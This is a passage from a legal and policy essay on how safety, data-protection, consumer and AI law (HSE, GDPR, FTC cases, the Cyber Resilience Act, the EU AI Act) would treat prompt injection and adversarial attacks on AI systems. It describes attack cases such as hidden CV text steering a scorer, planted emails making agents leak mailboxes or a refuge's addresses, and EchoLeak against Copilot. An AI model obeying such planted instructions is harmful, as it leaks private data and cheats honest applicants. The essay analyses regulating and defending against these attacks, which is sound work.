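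The weld study demonstrates this, although its purpose was to find out what the model relied on. The researchers took an X-ray showing lack of penetration, which the model had classified correctly, and adjusted the pixels step by step until the model classified the weld as sound. Some of the changes were in the dark region where the metal was missing. A contractor facing a £3,000 repair would have a motive to do the same. This might be difficult, because the researchers used the model's internal calculations to choose the changes. But the model's perfect score on 60 unaltered images of this defect doesn't measure how difficult it would be.

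Such an attack would invalidate the cost calculation. With ordinary images, the study's 1 in 64 chance of a miss adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each weld with lack of penetration. If the contractor could alter every image successfully, the chance of a miss would be 1 and the added cost about £97,500. The firm could not simply choose a figure in between, because the right figure depends on who wants to deceive the model, how skilled they are and whether they have found a method that works. The proportion of defective welds could also rise, since a contractor who knew he could hide defects would have less reason to prevent them.

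The human benchmark also fails to account for deliberate attacks. Waymo's record comes largely from ordinary traffic, so it doesn't measure how often its cars would crash if someone altered road signs to mislead them. People can be misled too, but a trick that fools one driver may not fool the next. Cars that run the same software are likely to share a weakness, so an attacker who finds it can use it against all of them until the company sends out an update. A fleet that had been safer than careful drivers for years could therefore have hundreds of crashes in an afternoon.

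The Department for Transport left cyber resilience out of its draft principles because it thinks other parts of the regulatory framework can deal with it better. This division is reasonable as long as nobody takes a good safety record as evidence that the cars can resist an attack. HSE includes cyber threats in the duty to reduce risk, which is closer to what prompt injection requires. Under HSE's approach, a firm would have to consider attacks even if its AI system made fewer ordinary mistakes than its staff.

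HSE has some experience of enforcing this duty without a reliable attack rate. HSE's *Cyber security* treats protecting industrial control systems as part of plant safety, and the agency published guidance for its inspectors in 2017. In a presentation to industry, HSE (2019) told operators to apply relevant good practice, drawn from international standards and advice from bodies including the NCSC. HSE concentrated on the systems that could cause a major accident or interrupt an essential service, because regulating every computer on a site would have been disproportionate. An inspector can check whether an operator has adopted the recommended protections without estimating how many people will try to break in.

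## Data breaches and the duty to defend against attackers

Data protection regulators also have to decide, without a reliable attack rate, whether a firm's defences were good enough. In the EU they apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving. Both cover personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person, so they apply to almost every AI agent that reads email. Under both laws, a controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A deployer that lets an agent read its customers' emails is normally a controller, and the provider that runs the model for it is often a processor.

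Article 32 requires both of them to "ensure a level of security appropriate to the risk". Under the British text, *Article 32 Security of processing*, they must take into account:

1. the state of the art, meaning the protection that is currently available;
2. the costs of implementation;
3. the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing;
4. how likely and how severe the risks are to people's rights and freedoms.

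Article 32 requires firms to weigh much the same factors as Australian employers do under their safety law, but it doesn't specify how heavily cost should count. It has no equivalent of Australia's gross disproportion test, so a firm can argue that a safeguard costing slightly more than it is worth is not "appropriate". The article is clearer that the relevant risk is to the people whose data the firm holds, so the firm cannot rely on its own risk tolerance.

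### A hacked tax agency in Bulgaria

In July 2019 the Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computers and published personal data online. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might use her data to blackmail, assault or kidnap her. The agency replied that it had taken all necessary precautions and was not liable for an attack by outsiders. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

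Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to apply the GDPR. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the CJEU held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the defences were inadequate. It said that the GDPR sets up a risk management system and "in no way purports to eliminate" risk. The GDPR also requires controllers to be able to show that their measures are appropriate, which would make no sense if they had to prevent every breach. So a deployer would not break Article 32 merely because one planted instruction had worked.

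The agency's argument about outsiders also failed. A controller is responsible for a criminal's attack if it made the breach possible by neglecting its own duties. It can avoid liability by proving that any such neglect did not cause the damage.

The CJEU told national courts to assess security in two stages. For an email agent, a court would first ask how likely a planted instruction is to make the agent forward private messages, and how badly that would hurt the people concerned. It would then ask whether the safeguards are appropriate to that risk, given the state of the art, their cost and the agent's purpose. The controller has some discretion, but the court must examine the measures, how the controller applied them and what effect they had. A written policy against forwarding messages would do little to show that security was appropriate if the software still allowed the agent to forward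 them.

The controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate, much as a British employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The judges reasoned that this burden encourages controllers to do everything they can to prevent breaches, and that without it the victims' right to compensation would lose much of its value. The agency knew how it had protected its database, while the woman suing it probably knew almost nothing about this. The rule also avoids the main objection to reversing the burden of proof in a criminal trial, because it applies here to a civil claim.

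National courts cannot treat an expert's report as always necessary, or as conclusive, so a deployer could not settle the matter with a favourable report from a security consultant. The judges thought that a recent review by an independent public authority might make an expert's report superfluous. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Cybercrime* (2023), led with a different point, that fear of misuse can itself count as damage, which matters for compensation.

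The judgment probably does not require a controller to buy every available safeguard, because the judges repeatedly listed cost among the factors to weigh. One passage seems stricter than the rest. It describes the required measures as intended to avoid a breach "in so far as it is at all possible", which, read alone, resembles the "physically possible" standard that Asquith rejected. British courts may take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU gave it after the UK had left the EU.

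### Asking the regulator first

The Bulgarian agency had to justify its security after it was hacked, but Article 36 of the GDPR requires some controllers to consult the regulator before they start processing personal data.

Under the GDPR, a controller that plans to process personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk must first assess the effects. If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before going ahead. The article is badly worded, because it refers to a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it, which could mean the risk before any safeguards. The GDPR's preamble makes it clearer that Article 36 is about what safety law calls residual risk, by describing a high risk that the controller cannot mitigate with appropriate measures, given the available technology and the cost.

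European data protection authorities gave examples of such risks in their 2017 guidelines, including a leak that could endanger someone's life and a risk that will obviously materialise, for instance because nobody has patched a well-known vulnerability. Prompt injection is also well known, and nobody knows how to patch it completely.

Suppose a refuge for victims of domestic violence wants an AI agent to answer its email, and the agent can look up residents' addresses. A planted instruction could make the agent send an address to a violent former partner. If the refuge blocked the agent's access to the addresses, the remaining risk might no longer be high. If it wanted to keep that access, it would have to consult the regulator first. The regulator would have eight weeks to reply, or fourteen for a complex case, and the refuge could not treat silence as approval. If the regulator thought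 the plan would break the GDPR, it could give written advice or forbid the processing.

NCSC's David C left it to a system's owner to decide whether the remaining risk was tolerable. Article 36 gives that decision to the regulator, before anyone has suffered harm. The procedure's main weakness is that the controller assesses its own risk, so a firm that calls the remaining risk moderate never has to consult the regulator. A regulator also could not examine every small firm's email agent within eight weeks. The procedure is better suited to a few dangerous uses, like the refuge's, than to routine ones.

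### What Capita had left undone

*Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), a statement from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes an attack on Capita, a large British outsourcing company. On 22 March 2023 an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. A high-priority alert appeared within ten minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the device, against a target response time of one hour. The intruder gained administrator privileges, copied nearly a terabyte of data and, on 31 March, launched ransomware and reset every password, locking staff out. The stolen data concerned 6.6 million people and included pension records and, for some, details of criminal convictions.

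The two main findings against Capita in the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) are that the company had not done enough to stop an intruder who controlled one machine from gaining wider powers and moving to others, and that it had not responded properly to alerts. Neither finding is about the employee's mistake. The ICO therefore judged Capita mainly on how far the attacker could go once inside, which is also the most useful question to ask about an AI agent.

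The most important safeguard Capita lacked was a tiered system of administrator accounts, in which people use their most powerful accounts only on the most sensitive servers and weaker accounts for everything else. Capita's powerful accounts could log on to ordinary machines, where they left behind traces of their passwords. An intruder who controlled one of those machines could use the traces to take over the account. Capita also had no system for granting high-level access only when someone needed it. The intruder eventually gained some control over eight sections of the network.

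In the year before the attack, Capita ran 139 penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system with the owner's permission. Testers reported this weakness in August 2022 and again in January and February 2023. Capita corrected one of the reported instances on 22 March 2023, the day the attack began, but only in the part of the business where the testers had found it. There was no evidence that anyone had ever tested the systems from which the intruder took the data.

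When the ICO asked why Capita had not acted on these reports everywhere, the company replied that it could not analyse them centrally because of its "federated business". But its own policy required every unit to send the reports to a central security office. The law firm HSF Kramer comments that companies in this position find it hard to argue that their policies did not describe known risks. The Coal Board lost *Edwards* because it had similarly failed to check an unsupported road.

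The ICO accepted that fitting these protections across a large network would be complex and might be expensive. It weighed this against the danger to millions of people but did not calculate a cost-benefit ratio, as HSE would. It relied more on evidence that the work was feasible. During the recovery, Microsoft used a script to set up the basic tiers, and the ICO found no practical reason why Capita could not have done this earlier.

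The ICO also expected more of Capita because of its size and resources, whereas HSE disregards what a firm can afford. Under the ICO's approach, a small business with an email agent might have to do less than a bank with the same agent and equally sensitive messages. That makes the law easier for small firms to follow, but a customer whose address leaks is in the same danger whichever firm leaked it. For severe harms, HSE's approach protects people better.

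When the ICO fined Capita, it used published guidance to establish the state of the art, including advice from Microsoft and a February 2018 NCSC guide to stopping intruders from moving through a network. The NCSC cannot fine anyone itself, but its warnings about prompt injection could acquire legal weight in the same way. If an agent with unrestricted access to a company's mailboxes leaked them, the ICO could cite the May 2026 advice from six national agencies against giving agents such access.

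Article 32 mentions the integrity of processing systems, and Capita argued that the attack had not affected integrity because the data remained unchanged. The ICO replied that the word refers to the system, and adopted an American definition under which a system has integrity when it performs its function "free from unauthorized manipulation". This reading could matter even more for AI, because a CV scorer that obeys hidden text does not meet the definition even if nobody steals or alters a CV. Article 32 might therefore require a recruiter to protect honest candidates from a cheat, which the Health and Safety at Work Act does not do. No court has to accept this extension of the ICO's reasoning, and a recruiter could reply that the article is meant to protect data, not the fairness of a competition.

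The ICO fined Capita's parent company £8 million as a controller and its pensions subsidiary £6 million as a processor. The subsidiary handled data for more than 600 pension schemes, which kept their own security duties. A provider that runs a model on its customers' data could face the same direct liability, and could not avoid it by telling deployers to be careful. The ICO first proposed £45 million, then reduced the total to £14 million, or about £2 for each person whose data the intruder took, after considering Capita's improvements, its help for the people affected and its agreement not to appeal.

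A company that deploys an AI agent would have less time to respond to an attack than Capita had. The intruder at Capita took a week to begin copying large amounts of data out of the network, so a prompt response to the first alert might have prevented most of the harm. An agent can forward a mailbox within seconds of reading a planted instruction. The deployer could not rely on a one-hour response target to prevent that and would need to restrict in advance what the agent can send.

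### The American test of unfairness

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Its consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), polices much of data security under a law against unfair business practices. A practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
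3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Judge Tjoflat recounted the origin of this test in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). The FTC had tried to ban all advertising to children as "immoral", and Congress had responded by cutting off its funding for several days. The FTC then wrote the test in 1980, and Congress later put the three conditions into the statute.

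An agent that leaked customers' emails could easily meet the first two conditions, since people who write to a company seldom know what software will read their message. Most of the argument would be over the third, because the company could point to faster and cheaper service. Regulators should compare the agent as deployed with the same agent given narrower permissions. If customers would get nearly the same service from an agent that could not send messages to new addresses, allowing it to do so has little benefit.

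The first of the two leading cases is *F.T.C. v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015), decided by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. Hackers had broken into the hotel group's systems three times. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at critical points in its network, left some customer files unencrypted and let some users keep default passwords. Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the case, arguing that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals have victimised the business itself, and that the FTC would next be suing supermarkets that were slow to sweep up banana peels. The court replied that a supermarket that left out so many peels that 619,000 customers fell would hardly deserve immunity. A company can be liable for harm that a criminal inflicts if the harm was foreseeable.

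Wyndham also complained that nobody had told it which security measures the law required. The Third Circuit held that the company was not entitled to that much precision. The statute calls for a cost-benefit analysis, in which a court compares the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security with the cost to consumers of stronger security. This is closer to Learned Hand's balance than to Asquith's. A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find against it. The FTC had published a guide to data security in 2007 and had brought similar complaints against other companies. The judges thought Wyndham had even less excuse once hackers had broken in twice, because by then its legal risk should have been "painfully clear".

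The judges did not decide whether Wyndham's security had been unfair, because the case had not reached that stage. But their reasoning would make it hard for a deployer to plead ignorance after one serious prompt injection, particularly if the deployer had left the agent's permissions unchanged.

LabMD, a laboratory that tested samples for cancer, had more success. Around 2005 someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music, on the billing manager's computer at LabMD, against company policy. The program made a 1,718-page file available to a network that had between two and five million users at any time. The file held the names, dates of birth and social security numbers of 9,300 people, along with codes for their laboratory tests. A security company called Tiversa downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. When LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the file to reach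 the FTC.

An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's complaint against LabMD because the agency had not shown that anyone had suffered substantial harm or was likely to. The FTC's commissioners reversed that decision in 2016. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the commissioners considered a practice potentially unfair if the possible injury was large, even if it was unlikely. They ordered LabMD to adopt a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

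The appeals court cancelled the order in 2018. Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been unfair, but held that the order was too vague for any court to enforce. He imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD had not adopted some measure, "x". LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable programme did not need x, the FTC's expert would disagree, and the judge could not tell from the order who was right. If the judge added x to the order, the FTC might come back for y and then z, until the court was helping to run the company. LabMD would meanwhile face a penalty of up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one.

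The two rulings are compatible. A court may use a general standard to judge what a company has already done, as in *Wyndham*, but an order that threatens penalties for future conduct has to be more specific. Tjoflat suggested that the FTC could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. The FTC announced in 2020 that it was making its data security orders more specific.

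An American order to reduce the risk of prompt injection "as low as reasonably practicable" would probably fail for the same reason as the LabMD order. Britain differs partly in who has to prove the case. The FTC must prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, so it loses when two equally good experts disagree, whereas in a British safety prosecution the employer would lose. But the burden of proof does not address Tjoflat's other concern, that a company should be able to tell in advance what an order requires.

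Specific orders can also go out of date. The FTC meant its order against LabMD to last at least 20 years, but a requirement to install a particular prompt injection filter might be useless within a year. An order limiting what an AI agent may do, such as by barring it from sending attachments to people outside the company, would probably stay useful for longer.

### Products with known vulnerabilities

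The GDPR applies to firms that handle personal data. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to manufacturers of hardware and software. It requires them to make products available "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", which seems to rule out many AI products.

The Act also covers online processing if the manufacturer is responsible for the software and the product needs the processing to perform one of its functions. An email program that relies on its maker's own online model would fall under the Act, but a chatbot that people use only through a website probably would not. It is less clear whether the Act covers a program whose maker rents the model from another company.

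Under the Act as adopted, manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. So an AI company has about a year to determine whether it can legally keep selling a product that is vulnerable to prompt injection.

Prompt injection easily fits the Act's definition of a vulnerability, which is a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. The vulnerability is exploitable if it could be "effectively used by an adversary under practical operational conditions". Exploitability depends on the product as well as the model. If an assistant can only summarise one document for the person who uploaded it, an attacker may be able to distort the summary but do little else. A manufacturer can therefore make the flaw much less exploitable by removing the assistant's tools.

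Whether the vulnerability is "known" depends on what counts as one vulnerability. In June 2025 the security firm Aim disclosed EchoLeak, a way of making Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data by sending an employee a single email. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and gave it its own entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but Copilot was still generally susceptible to planted instructions. If each working method of attack is a separate vulnerability, Microsoft removed a known one and could keep selling Copilot. If the general susceptibility is the vulnerability, it is already known, and no manufacturer could lawfully sell an agent that reads strangers' email and could do serious harm.

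The rule's qualifying words help manufacturers somewhat. It applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" that the manufacturer must carry out, and only "where applicable". A separate requirement is for "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", which is close to the standard in Article 32. A manufacturer could argue that all the requirements are about managing risk, so a flaw that it has reduced as far as it can should not keep the product off the market. A regulator could answer that the legislators used "appropriate" in the separate requirement and chose to leave it out of this rule. A manufacturer that thinks a requirement does not apply must also justify that in the product's technical documents. An unfixable vulnerability would be an odd reason to give, because exploitable vulnerabilities are what the rule covers.

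The most workable reading is that the ban covers specific attack methods the manufacturer knows about, while the general susceptibility falls under the duty to provide appropriate security. A product open to prompt injection could then comply if its maker had blocked the known methods and limited what an attacker could achieve with a new one. This reading gives manufacturers a reason not to look for new methods, but the Act partly counters that by requiring them to test their products regularly. The reading also leaves a problem with methods that a manufacturer can block only some of the time. If a known attack still works once in 50 attempts, an attacker who can send hundreds of emails can use it effectively, and the product would seem to violate the ban.

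The Cyber Resilience Act contains little about AI specifically. An AI system classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act can satisfy that law's cybersecurity article by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. Under the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble, the manufacturer's risk assessment should also cover weaknesses specific to AI, such as adversarial attacks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from. The legislators evidently expected manufacturers to sell AI products with such weaknesses after assessing them, which is another reason to doubt that they meant to ban every product open to prompt injection.

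The reporting duty already applies, including to products that were on the market before it began. A manufacturer that learns that an attacker is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. These deadlines suit an ordinary software flaw, which is found and then fixed. If prompt injection as a whole counts as one vulnerability, a manufacturer would report it once and never owe a final report, because no fix would become available. If every new wording counts as a separate vulnerability, the manufacturer of a popular agent might have to file reports every day.

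Reporting each new method of attack once, whatever its wording, would be more useful. If criminals had used EchoLeak, it would have required one report, however many variants of the email they sent. Regulators would then begin to learn how often attacks on real products succeed and how much they harm victims, which they cannot learn from laboratory success rates. Deployers could use the same information to estimate their own risk if the authorities published enough of it.

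## The EU AI Act and "acceptable" residual risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026, regulates AI systems mainly by how people use them. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and leaves most others almost unregulated. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts CVs. Under Article 9, providers must manage the risks of these systems so that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable".

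The Act does not define "acceptable", and Article 9 does not mention cost. EU legislators argued over both points while drafting the Act, and an earlier dispute about medical devices had shown the problems that can arise when a safety rule does not settle them.

### "As far as possible" in medical device law

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) found that this wording closely followed the EU's rules on medical devices.

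Device manufacturers manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971. The 2009 edition treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP, which let manufacturers consider the cost of a safeguard. The Commission objected in 2010. A later European edition made clear that manufacturers had to reduce all risks as far as possible, "without there being room for economic considerations".

The bodies that certify devices then reported that nobody knew "where to stop reducing risk" before selling a product. An engineer can nearly always add another alarm or run another test. Some consultants advised manufacturers who wanted to consider costs to "create a separate document for that purpose". Fraser and Bello y Villarino read this as advice to hide the analysis. The consultants may only have wanted to separate business risks from risks to patients, but either way a certifier reading the safety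 file would not have learned why the manufacturer had rejected a safeguard.

Certifiers now accept state-of-the-art safeguards as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced risks as far as possible. In the device industry, "state of the art" seems to mean roughly current good practice. Manufacturers consider cost when they develop those practices, so cost still influences how far they reduce risks, but no manufacturer has to defend that trade-off openly.

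The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices made the rule that manufacturers must reduce risks "as far as possible" more workable by defining it to mean as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. For example, a manufacturer could make an electrosurgical unit safer by reducing its power, but the regulation does not require reducing it so far that the unit no longer works. The Commission left this definition out when it borrowed the phrase for the AI Act.

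### Reasonableness and rights

Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted the legislators to replace "as far as possible" with a reasonableness test. Courts deciding negligence claims already consider how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, what a precaution costs and how much less useful it would make the activity. For example, nobody limits cars to five kilometres an hour, although this would save lives. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that a provider who has to weigh these factors openly is easier to hold to account than one who claims to have ignored cost.

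They also thought that "as far as possible" would give large technology companies too much influence, because smaller firms look to them for good practice. In early 2023, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI. If other firms then treated Google's practice as the state of the art, one company's commercial decision would have lowered the legal standard for all of them.

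Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise. They argued that its margin in favour of safety suits AI because the margin can grow with the risk, and AI carries a small chance of very serious harm.

Weighing costs is more controversial when the harm is to someone's rights. The Act covers risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, as well as risks to health and safety. Suppose an AI system that screens benefit claims wrongly rejects 50 disabled people a year, and each loses €1,000 before winning an appeal. If preventing this would cost €2 million a year, 40 times the money lost, the provider could leave the fault in place even with a disproportion factor of 10.

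This seems wrong because the claimants have lost more than money. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note the objection that measuring the value of a fundamental right is inherently contradictory. In 2020 the European Parliament called for the "utmost precaution" over automated decisions in justice and law enforcement. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that commercial providers have an interest in settling doubts in whichever way costs them less, and that a strict rule at least signals that regulators will not tolerate recklessness.

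But the Act also weighs rights against other interests. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of emotion recognition, which the Act bans in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons. This exception weighs one person's rights against people's health and safety, which is easier to defend than weighing rights against a company's expenses. A sensible rule would treat serious discrimination much as HSE treats risks above its upper tolerability limit, where cost almost never justifies accepting the risk. Below that limit, cost could count. The provider of the benefits system would have to stop it from unfairly rejecting disabled people, whatever the expense, but could weigh the cost of reducing random errors that affected all claimants equally.

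### What the legislators chose

The final text took something from each side:

| | Commission draft, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far design must reduce risk | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
| Test for residual risk | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
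| Role for outsiders | None | Experts and stakeholders, "when relevant" | None |

The legislators dropped Parliament's "reasonably" from the test for residual risk but used the word in Article 9(3), which limits the whole article to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through design or technical information. That provision came from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments.

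That limit should not exempt prompt injection from Article 9, because providers can mitigate the flaw, for example by restricting what the system can do. A provider might argue that Article 9 does not apply because nobody can eliminate the flaw, but that reading would remove the duty to manage a risk just when the risk was hardest to control. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist with a question about whether any foreseeable risks cannot reasonably be mitigated. A provider of a CV scorer who answered "prompt injection" would be wrongly treating a risk that cannot be eliminated as one that cannot be mitigated.

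### Whether cost may count

Read alone, "technically feasible" is stricter than ALARP because it describes what engineers can do regardless of cost. But Article 9 also refers to "appropriate and targeted" measures and to "an appropriate balance" in carrying them out, which leaves room to consider cost.

Suppose a safeguard would prevent €100,000 of harm. Whether the provider must adopt it depends on how a court reads Article 9:

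| Reading | Safeguard costs €300,000 | Safeguard costs €5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost never counts | Required | Required |
| ALARP, with a disproportion factor of 10 | Required | Not required |
| Cost must not exceed benefit | Not required | Not required |

The first reading is hard to apply to language models. A provider could always replace the model in a CV scorer with older software that follows fixed rules and would not obey a hidden instruction. If cost and lost usefulness never counted, Article 9 might require every provider to do this. The legislators can hardly have meant that, because Article 15 requires providers to defend AI models against manipulated inputs, and this duty would have no purpose if nobody sold systems containing such models.

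*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, an article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation, supports the second reading, arguing that the high-risk rules put ALARP into practice. It also treats the phrase "as far as possible" as another way of expressing ALARP. That phrase remains in Article 15's rule on systems that keep learning after sale.

The Act's words do not establish this, since neither "reasonably practicable" nor "grossly disproportionate" appears in Article 9 or Article 15. The Commission also rejected the claim in ISO 14971 that "as far as possible" means ALARP. The article's references need checking too. It cites Article 52 for the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, but that was the draft's numbering, and the duty is in Article 50 of the final Act.

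ALARP would still be a good way to interpret Article 9, because it lets providers consider cost without letting them refuse a safeguard just because it costs slightly more than it saves. But a court would have to add this margin between cost and benefit itself, as Asquith did in *Edwards*. Until one does, a court could read Article 9 more strictly and rule against a provider that refused a safeguard because of its cost, or read it more leniently and rule against a regulator that demanded an expensive one.

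The Act also goes further than *Edwards* by legally requiring a provider who has done everything feasible to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, though it sets no limit for what counts as acceptable. British law leaves that judgment largely to HSE's tolerability limits, which have no legal force of their own.

### Who does the judging

Article 9 requires the residual risk to be judged acceptable but does not specify who judges it, and in practice the provider does. For example, the provider of a CV-scoring system normally assesses its own compliance before selling the product, without an outside certifier, although regulators can investigate later. Yet the Commission wrote in 2000 that judging an acceptable level of risk for society was "an eminently political responsibility".

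Gasiola and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidance contains a method for calculating risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but doesn't specify how to measure or combine them. The researchers warn that if providers and deployers choose the method, they may engage in "risk hacking", choosing measurements that make a system look safer than it is. For example, the provider of a CV scorer could report the tiny average harm per applicant instead of the larger harm to each honest candidate who lost a job to a cheat.

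Article 9(8) makes this somewhat harder by requiring providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose. If a provider decides in advance that hidden instructions may change at most 1% of scores, and testers change 3%, it cannot simply declare 3% acceptable afterwards. But it can still choose a generous threshold at the start, or test against weak attacks.

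*AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, was supposed to help. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Once the Commission publishes a reference to a "harmonised" standard like this one in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard complies with the matching part of the Act. A provider could therefore set its own limit, meet it and be presumed to comply with Article 9.

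The draft is still useful. It provides for written criteria, a file recording how the provider applied them, and separate evaluations of each residual risk and of the overall risk, and an annex covers setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights. An inspector could at least compare different providers' reasoning. But the draft defines the state of the art as what is "generally accepted as good practice in technology", which brings back the problem that certifiers had with medical devices. If most providers of CV scorers tolerate a high rate of successful attacks, a new provider could cite them as evidence that doing so is good practice.

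The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing guidance on what counts as acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted public regulators to do this with the people affected. For a system that scores CVs, job applicants and recruiters could help decide which errors matter most, and the regulator could then set a minimum standard that providers' own criteria could not fall below.

### Attacks through the input

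The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but only "resilient" against outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. It lists "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate, a description that covers a CV with hidden instructions.

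The Act requires defences to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes from this wording that the Act does not expect complete resistance to attacks. As under the GDPR, one successful attack would therefore not by itself prove non-compliance.

Nolte and colleagues think the duty against attacks is slightly weaker than the duty against accidents because it lacks the words "as possible". They suggest the reason is that providers have less control over attackers than over their own errors. Providers do have less control over how many attacks occur and how ingenious they are, but they still control how much damage a successful attack can do. For example, a provider can prevent a CV scorer from rejecting anyone without human review, however clever the hidden text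 in a CV is. A regulator should therefore not accept the attacker's skill as an excuse for giving the system unnecessary powers.

The three researchers also stress that Article 15 applies to the whole system, while most research on defences concerns the model alone. They would assess each component, including databases, interfaces and the software that processes inputs and outputs. This supports the Australian agency's preference for controls in the harness. A provider could comply even if its model were fairly easy to mislead, provided the surrounding software showed the recruiter any text invisible on the page and flagged the CV for checking.

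Providers could still choose flattering measurements. Researchers often measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs with its accuracy on altered ones. Suppose a scorer judges 95% of ordinary CVs correctly and 93% of CVs with hidden instructions. That small difference could be misleading if most of the altered CVs came from strong candidates, because they deserved an interview anyway and obeying the instruction would seldom count as an error. The provider should test the scorer on weak candidates who cheat, since they have the most to gain. CEN-CENELEC sent out a separate draft on cybersecurity, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for comment in May 2026, and it would be a good place for rules on such tests.

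### What the recruiter owes

Articles 9 and 15 apply to providers. As a deployer, the recruiter has different duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. The main ones are to:

1. use the system according to the provider's instructions;
2. assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
3. monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months;
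4. tell candidates that an AI system is helping to make decisions about them;
5. suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk.

Article 26 does not require the recruiter to compare safeguards, calculate whether an extra one is worth its cost, or consider going back to human readers. A recruiter who carefully followed poor instructions might comply with most of it. The British test, by contrast, requires the firm that runs an activity to ask what more it could do.

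The duty to suspend use depends on whether the system presents a risk. EU product law, which the Act relies on here, says a product presents a risk only if the danger exceeds what is "reasonable and acceptable" for its intended purpose. General susceptibility to prompt injection probably would not meet that definition if the provider had limited the damage, so knowing about it would not require every recruiter to stop at once. But a recruiter who discovered that candidates were sharing a hidden sentence that reliably produced interviews probably would have to suspend use.

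A recruiter can also become a provider without meaning to, because Article 25 gives that role to anyone who changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A firm that instructed an ordinary chatbot to score applicants could take on the duties in Articles 9 and 15, even though it could not retrain the model and might know little about how the developer had tested it. If the firm instead bought a product intended for recruitment, the seller would keep those duties.

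### Agents outside the high-risk rules

Most AI agents are not high-risk under the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses such as exam scoring, credit scoring, recruitment and safety components in transport or surgery. An agent that answers a company's email, pays its invoices or browses the web is not on the list. Its provider does not have to satisfy Article 9, even if a planted instruction could make the agent send a year's profits to a thief.

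The AI Act's high-risk list depends mainly on the field in which people use a system, not on what an attacker could make it do. A CV scorer that can only produce a number is on the list, while an email agent with access to the company bank account is not. The email agent could become high-risk if the firm also used it to rank job applications. Data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act may still apply to agents outside the list, but neither contains Article 9's test of acceptable residual risk.

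Article 6(3) lets a provider treat even a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does only a minor preparatory task. Gasiola and colleagues see this as another opportunity for risk hacking, since the provider assesses the risk that determines its own obligations. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The guidelines would be more useful if they treated access to untrusted text as a reason for caution when a provider claims this exemption.

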